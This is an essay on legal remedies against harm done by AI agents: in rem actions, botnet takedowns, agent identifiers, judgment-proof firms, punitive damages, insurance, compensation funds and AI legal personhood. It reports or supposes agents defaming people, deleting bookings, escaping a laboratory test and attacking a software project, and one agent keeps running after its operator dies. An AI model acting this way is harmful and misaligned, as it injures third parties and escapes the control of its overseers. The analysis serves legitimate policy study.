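Maritime law is the most useful model. If negligent navigation causes one ship to damage another, American law gives the victim a lien on the ship at fault. A marshal can arrest that ship in port, and the owner usually posts a bond to get it released. If nobody appears, the court sells the ship and pays the claimants from the proceeds. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though the collision was the fault of a pilot whom the law had required the ship to take on. Victims can therefore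 recover from the value of a ship for a wrong that its owner did not commit and could not have prevented. Roman noxal surrender let the owner choose whether to hand over the wrongdoer, but a court can take a ship without the owner's consent.

Governments use a similar procedure, called forfeiture, to take property connected with crime. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the Justice Department seized 63.7 bitcoins of the ransom, then worth about $2.3 million. It could do this because the FBI had the private key, the secret code that controls the wallet. Forfeited property goes to the government, though victims can petition for a share.

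In 1999 Congress let trade mark owners sue domain names because, as *Lucent Techs., Inc. v. Lucentsucks.com* recounts, people who registered other companies' trade marks as web addresses often gave false names. Under the U.S. Code's *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, an owner can sue the name if it violates her rights and she cannot find the registrant or bring him before an American court. To show that she cannot find him, she must write to the addresses he gave and publish notice as the court directs. Lucent sued eight days after writing, and the judge dismissed the case because that was too soon.

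A court can cancel the domain name or transfer it to the trade mark owner, but it can't award damages. The judge in *Harrods Limited v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* ruled out claims that depend on personal liability, although an appeals court later allowed some infringement claims in the same form of action. The suit must also be brought where the registrar or registry is located, according to an appeals court ruling on Justia about 57 names that Mattel wanted cancelled or transferred. That is less restrictive than it sounds, because the registry for every ".com" address is in Virginia. Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions' *Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act* (2008) describes a case in which a court there ordered the registry, acting alone, to cancel a name.

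MJ Rathbun's blog used the agent's own name under GitHub's domain, so this law would not have helped Shambaugh.

### Which thing is the agent?

A ship that causes a collision is also worth enough to cover the damage. With an agent, the account it used to do the harm is usually worthless, and any money is in a separate wallet. Different companies also control different parts of the agent.

| Target | Who can disable or hold it | What the victim gains |
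|---|---|---|
| Account | The platform | The posts stop until the operator opens another account |
| Domain name | The registry or registrar | The site loses its address |
| Rented server | The hosting company | The agent stops, and the host can preserve its logs |
| Access to a hosted model | The model's provider | The agent stops until it gets another model |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | An exchange, or the issuer of some tokens | The money stays where it is |
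| Copy of the model | Whoever holds it | Almost nothing, because identical copies exist |

The server is usually the best target for a court order. American courts have allowed similar orders against botnets, networks of infected computers that obey a hidden controller. In 2010 Microsoft sued unnamed defendants and got an order disabling 277 domain names that controlled the Waledac botnet. The following year, American marshals helped Microsoft seize servers that ran another botnet, Rustock. The Justice Department then got permission to replace the servers of a third, Coreflood, with one that told the malicious software on infected computers to stop running. Nobody had to identify the controller before getting these orders. But the cases depended on the resources of Microsoft or the government, and an agent that uses paid accounts is less obviously unlawful than software on hijacked machines.

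Courts have made their most inventive orders when the defendant is known only by a crypto wallet. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022), an English judge let a fraud victim serve papers by sending a digital token to the wallets that had received his money. According to Blake Morgan's *High Court permits service by non-fungible token*, the court also froze the cryptocurrency and found it arguable that the exchanges held it on trust for him. In a later case, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *High Court grants injunctions and summary judgment against unknown fraudsters* describes a worldwide freezing order against whoever controlled certain wallets. D'Aloia lost at trial against one of the exchanges in 2024 because he couldn't prove that his coins had reached it.

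These claimants were tracing their own money. A person whose reputation an agent has damaged owns nothing in its wallet, and a freezing order would only stop the money from moving while she sued. The US Supreme Court held in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977) that the presence of property doesn't by itself give a court power over an unrelated claim against its owner. A legislature would probably have to create a lien on an agent's wallet, like the lien on a ship, before she could collect from it.

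### Collars for agents

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares agents to dogs and wild animals. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he calls the agent that attacked Shambaugh a "fox", meaning that it was not very dangerous and had no owner. But its owner had come forward five months before the interview, so a better comparison is a dog without a collar. Weinstock's proposal addresses the problem of unidentified owners. A bank's website could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier naming its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

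Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that agents carry identifiers and that those who deploy them keep activity logs, so that somebody harmed by an agent could trace it. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that companies renting out computing power should check who their largest customers are, as banks do. That proposal concerned the training of very powerful models, and an agent such as MJ Rathbun needs far less computing power. Payment accounts with model providers would be a better place to check identity, except for operators who run downloaded models at home.

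The privacy objection is serious. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and people may also need software that publishes without exposing them. In 2007 South Korea began requiring users of large websites to verify their identities. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. By then hackers had stolen the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean sites.

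Open-source developers object that anyone can delete the identifying code from free software, so the rule would burden honest volunteers and miss the operators it was meant for. Having websites check for agents would avoid this problem, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Websites might then have to ask every visitor to prove they are human.

A reasonable compromise is to give each agent a public identifier, like a number plate, and keep the operator's name in a registry that the public can't see. A victim would quote the identifier to a court, which would apply something like the *Dendrite* test before releasing the name. Hackers would still have reason to target the registry, so it should hold as little data as possible.

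As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States appears to require AI agents in general to carry an identifier that leads to their operator. Existing measures are much weaker. ChatGPT's agent has signed its web requests cryptographically since 2025, so a website can tell whose product is visiting but not which customer sent it. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not who runs it. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 recommends linking each agent's identity to somebody accountable. China already requires real names behind online accounts.

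### The café owner in cases C and D

If the operator is anonymous (case C), the café owner should use the deleted bookings, rather than the false statement about a conviction, to find him. Breaking into a computer is not speech, so a judge has less reason to protect the intruder's anonymity. The booking platform's logs may contain the address from which the agent connected. Suspecting the rival next door because the rival benefits isn't enough to win a lawsuit.

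Finding the operator may cost more than it is worth. Suppose she needs information from three companies in turn, and each request costs 3,000 euros and has a 70 per cent chance of success. She stops if one fails, so she should expect to spend about 6,600 euros for a 34 per cent chance of a name. Even if the operator then paid all 12,000 euros, her expected recovery would be about 4,100 euros, less than the expected cost of the search. If the platform and other cafés had lost bookings to the same agent, they could share the cost.

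Even if nobody can identify who ran the agent, a notice under the English or European rules may get the post removed. An American host can refuse, and the victim would then have to rely on the host's own policies or on her copyright in the photograph used to make the synthetic image.

In case D, the operator has died and the agent is still running, so his estate may be a defendant. Under an English statute of 1934, most claims survive against a dead person's estate, even if the damage happened after the death, provided that he would have been liable had he lived. She could argue that he was careless in leaving the agent without a way to stop it, but a negligence claim for the bookings would still face the rule against recovering pure economic loss. The statute excludes defamation, so the estate would owe her nothing for the false conviction.

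Stopping the agent doesn't require a lawsuit if a company will act. The victim can report the intrusion to the hosting company, and the family can tell the bank, which will normally freeze the account that pays the fees. The bank cannot help if the agent pays from its own wallet. A wallet with 600 euros would keep a server that costs 20 euros a month running for two and a half years, and an agent that earned money could go on longer. An identifier that expired unless a living person renewed it would let hosts cut off such an agent without waiting for a victim to complain.

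## Who pays when the responsible party cannot?

Finding an agent's operator does the victim little good if the operator has no money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that inability to pay also affects behavior before any accident, because someone who could cause more harm than they can pay for has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a firm with 10 million dollars in assets runs agents that have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 1 billion. The expected loss is 10 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is 1 per cent of 10 million, or 100,000 dollars. A safeguard that costs 1 million and halves the risk would spare other people 5 million a year on average. It would save the firm only 50,000, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

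The firm also gains nothing by cutting the loss from an accident from 1 billion to 100 million, because either loss would bankrupt it, even though the cut would save victims 900 million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly argues that AI companies have no financial reason to care about further harm once they are bankrupt.

Negligence reduces the problem a little, because a careful firm owes no damages. Suppose the safeguard cost 80,000 dollars. Under strict liability the firm would skip it, because it would cut the firm's expected liability by only 50,000 dollars. If a court would call skipping it negligent, the safeguard removes the whole 100,000 dollars of expected liability, and the firm buys it. If the safeguard cost 1 million dollars, the firm would skip it under either rule.

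Firms like this one don't insure voluntarily either. A fair premium for 1 billion dollars of cover would be 10 million dollars, which is everything the firm owns, and 99 per cent of it would pay for losses that the firm would never bear without insurance.

Leading laboratories are much richer, but a large enough loss could still exceed what they can pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions damages in the hundreds of billions if an AI system running critical infrastructure failed. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its policies did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with book authors (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI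 disaster could be too big*).

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to collect for uninsurable disasters in advance. When an AI causes a smaller harm that the same precautions would have prevented, the victim would receive punitive damages, meaning money beyond her loss, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

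punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could be made to pay for. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is all the ordinary, payable harm the developer could expect to cause. EP measures how closely the victim's expected harm tracks the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all payable harms.

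Suppose an agent that escaped from a laboratory deleted the café owner's bookings, and the test also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 100-billion-euro disaster. N is then 10 million euros. If the laboratory could expect to cause 2 million euros of ordinary losses, her 12,000-euro loss is 0.6 per cent of that total, and she would receive 0.6 per cent of N, or 60,000 euros, on top of compensation for her loss. If her injury was only half as closely related to the larger risk as the average injury, she would receive an extra 30,000 euros instead.

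Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. If the system also carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of all human lives, which is 80 billion dollars at 10 million dollars a life for 8 billion people. Few developers could pay that, so a remedy for the judgment-proof problem would face the same problem. That may be why Weil and colleagues also recommend making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI.

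Trout (2024) also objects, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that the proposal may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process and that small harms that track catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary wildly and thinks developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. The constitutional objection is strong for very large awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards should reach ten times the compensation. The café owner's 60,000 euros would pass that test, but the clinical trial award almost certainly would not.

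Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and answers that the formula must put heavy weight on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer that prevented only the small accidents would save less. But a jury would have to estimate that connection, which is the number people know least about. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that liability works poorly for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning.

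The Hugging Face intrusion was a warning, close to the near miss Weil has in mind. It also exposes a practical weakness of punitive damages, which require a victim who sues for their own loss, and Hugging Face has not sued. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejects the view, shared by Ramakrishnan, that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. The Hugging Face case seems to support Ramakrishnan, at least about near misses.

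Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power and cover the uninsurable losses itself. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a survey that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted, a method meant to encourage honesty. Developers would still want to understate the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee. The government could collect the fee without a jury verdict or an accident, but a legislature would have to enact the scheme. Trout also admits that a government couldn't compensate for human extinction either.

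### Making people insure

In Shavell's analysis, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If the firm with 10 million dollars must insure for the full billion, the fair premium is 10 million a year, and the firm will run its agents only if they are worth that much. If the insurer can observe the safeguard that halves the risk, it will cut the premium by 5 million, and the firm will spend 1 million on the safeguard. If the insurer can't observe it, the fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than it did without insurance, when an accident would have cost it its own assets.

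An insurer could check whether an agent needs permission before it logs in to a new system, or whether somebody watches a laboratory's tests live. Checking how well a developer trained a model would be much harder. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more promising for operators' controls than for the model itself.

Legislators could require a minimum level of assets instead, but that excludes people who could pay for the average harm but not the worst one. In Shavell's example, the owner of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 would have to show $2 million in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion. For AI agents, such a rule would protect large laboratories from small competitors and have little effect on anonymous hobbyists.

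Insurers are meanwhile showing more interest in excluding harm done by AI from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to business liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for the last category, which normally includes libel. The third applies to injury and damage caused by a business's products or finished work. Regulators have rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

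If the rival café ran the agent, the rival's liability policy might have been the café owner's only realistic source of money for the deleted bookings and the false accusation. The broadest clause would remove cover for both.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now openly cover AI errors, while many older policies don't mention AI, so whether they pay depends on how a court describes the loss. The study relied on insurers' public statements, and the actual contracts may be narrower. Its clearest example of a new problem for insurers is dependence on a few models. Insurance works by pooling losses that are unlikely to happen together, but one developer's mistake could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

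John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money from selling cover, but he is probably right. All kinds of software now contain generative AI, so a clause excluding anything "arising out of" it could leave ordinary accidents uninsured.

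### Funds that pay without a defendant

Three existing schemes pay victims whom an ordinary lawsuit would leave with nothing.

| Scheme | Who pays | What a victim is spared | What the scheme gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Motor Insurers' Bureau | Motor insurers, through a levy | Finding the driver | Most claims for property alone when the vehicle is unknown |
| US nuclear liability (Price-Anderson Act) | Insurers, then all reactor operators | Depending on one company's solvency | Liability above a cap |
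| US vaccine injury programme | A tax on each dose | Proving fault | Large awards for suffering, and most claims against the maker |

British motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau in 1946 and now fund it through premiums, at several hundred million pounds a year. A person injured by a hit-and-run driver applies to the Bureau, which investigates and pays if the unknown driver would probably have been liable, so compensation still depends on fault. The Bureau generally doesn't pay for property damaged by an unidentified vehicle unless the accident also caused a significant injury, partly because drivers could dent their own cars and blame a stranger. A fund for AI victims would face the same risk of fraud, since a café could delete its own bookings and blame an AI agent.

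The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, covers nuclear accidents in three layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts them at about 500 million dollars from ordinary insurers, about 13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and then the government. The industry's share is now nearer 16 billion, because operators can owe up to 166 million for each of about 95 reactors after an accident at any one of them. Operators' liability is capped at the total of the first two layers, and beyond that Congress has promised only to review the accident and do what it thinks necessary. Insurers paid about 71 million dollars after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the other two layers remain untested.

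*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes and notes that the government could demand security measures in return for its guarantee. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also thinks the nuclear precedent worked, mainly because insurers had reason to study the risks. But he notes in his other paper that the government set its own nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by running a smaller plant but not by being more careful.

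The vaccine programme has paid more than 5 billion dollars to roughly 12,000 people since 1988. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. If a patient develops a listed injury within a listed time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, and it usually pays her lawyer even if she loses. In return, payment for pain and suffering is capped at 250,000 dollars, the injury must normally last more than six months, and she must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which nobody decided whether the vaccine caused the injury.

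That design works best for harm that no person clearly caused, because a victim need only show what happened to her. Legislators would have to list the events it covers, such as an agent deleting records without authorisation. The cost could be low. If one task in a million causes a loss of 12,000 euros, a levy of 1.2 cents a task would cover every loss before administrative costs. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless operators the same, so the rate would need to rise for operators or developers with worse records.

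*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation could leave profits in private hands while the public pays for losses. A levy on the industry avoids most of this problem. The paper reports that few scholars want a fund financed entirely by the state unless the government is deeply involved in creating the risk. The British test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project would fit that exception.

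### Suing the agent itself

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for the damage they cause. The next year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. By October 2020 the Parliament had dropped it and said that AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised the idea again in a July 2025 discussion paper but made no recommendation. HSF Kramer notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft didn't mention the suggestion.

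The case for making an agent a defendant depends on four claims:

- no person or company can answer for the harm;
- the law can treat something without a human mind as a person;
- the agent has money, or the law can make somebody give it some;
- a claim against the agent adds to the victim's claims against people, and does not replace them.

When a laboratory or a known business runs the agent, someone other than the agent can answer for the harm. An agent run anonymously still has an operator, even if the victim can't find him. The claim that nobody else can answer is most plausible when the operator has died, though he may have left an estate, and the model usually has a developer.

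The law can treat a mindless thing as a person with little difficulty, because it already does so with companies. But companies act through human directors whom a court can punish.

Money is a much bigger obstacle, because an agent without assets could not pay damages. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. These could solve the problem, but the insurer or the fund would then pay, and giving the agent legal personality would add hardly anything. Motor insurance pays for accidents without the car being a legal person.

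The strongest objection to giving agents legal personality is that owners would use them to avoid liability. A laboratory could make each agent a separate legal person with 10,000 euros, and lose no more than that when one of them emptied a booking system. The law professor Nadia Batenka criticises the common view that AI should gain legal rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, because it would encourage developers to escape liability by releasing their least predictable systems. She would instead give more autonomous systems fewer rights and duties. That would protect victims from owners who use agents to avoid liability, but it would make it even harder to sue an agent that has nobody in charge of it.

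In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims. Their main aim is to prevent conflict between humans and AI, rather than to compensate victims. If humans and powerful AI systems have conflicting goals and no way to make binding deals, each side has reason to strike first, whereas trade gives both something to lose. A victim could also collect damages from an AI that owned property. The argument depends on the AI caring about keeping what it owns, and the money in an agent's wallet today ordinarily belongs to its operator.

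Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws stop an owner from telling a victim to sue the agent, but they don't make the owner liable. They also don't clearly stop the owner from putting the agent in a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows software to control a company with no human members. Most states require no minimum capital. A court can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but only if it can find the owners.

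### What the café owner would collect

None of the three existing schemes covers her, so the table assumes that a legislature has adapted each one to cover financial losses caused by AI agents. The last two rows show her own insurance and a claim against the agent as a legal person.

| Source of money | Anonymous operator (case C) | Dead operator (case D) | False conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau | 12,000 euros if the operator was probably careless | The same | Nothing |
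| Developers' pool like Price-Anderson | 12,000 euros if she can identify the model | The same | Nothing |
| Fund like the vaccine programme | 12,000 euros if deleted records are on its list | The same | A capped sum, if her distress is serious and lasting |
| Her own cyber insurance | 12,000 euros less the excess, if the policy covers AI | The same | Usually nothing |
| The agent as a legal person | Whatever a court can reach in its wallet | 600 euros, if that is all the wallet holds | A judgment that the claim is false, and a share of the same wallet |

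Of these, she could buy only her own insurance today. Shavell notes that well-informed victims can solve the compensation problem by insuring themselves, though she would be paying for a risk that other people create. Of the funds, the vaccine model would serve her best, because she is unlikely to know how careful an anonymous or dead operator was.

Even a generous payment would leave much of the harm from the false claim of a conviction and the synthetic image in place. Neighbours who read the post would still believe it, and the image might still be circulating. The victim needs somebody to remove the material and establish publicly that she has no conviction. A fund could do part of this cheaply by investigating the accusation, publishing its finding and paying someone to send removal notices. It couldn't make people read the finding, and an apology from its administrator would mean little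 to her.
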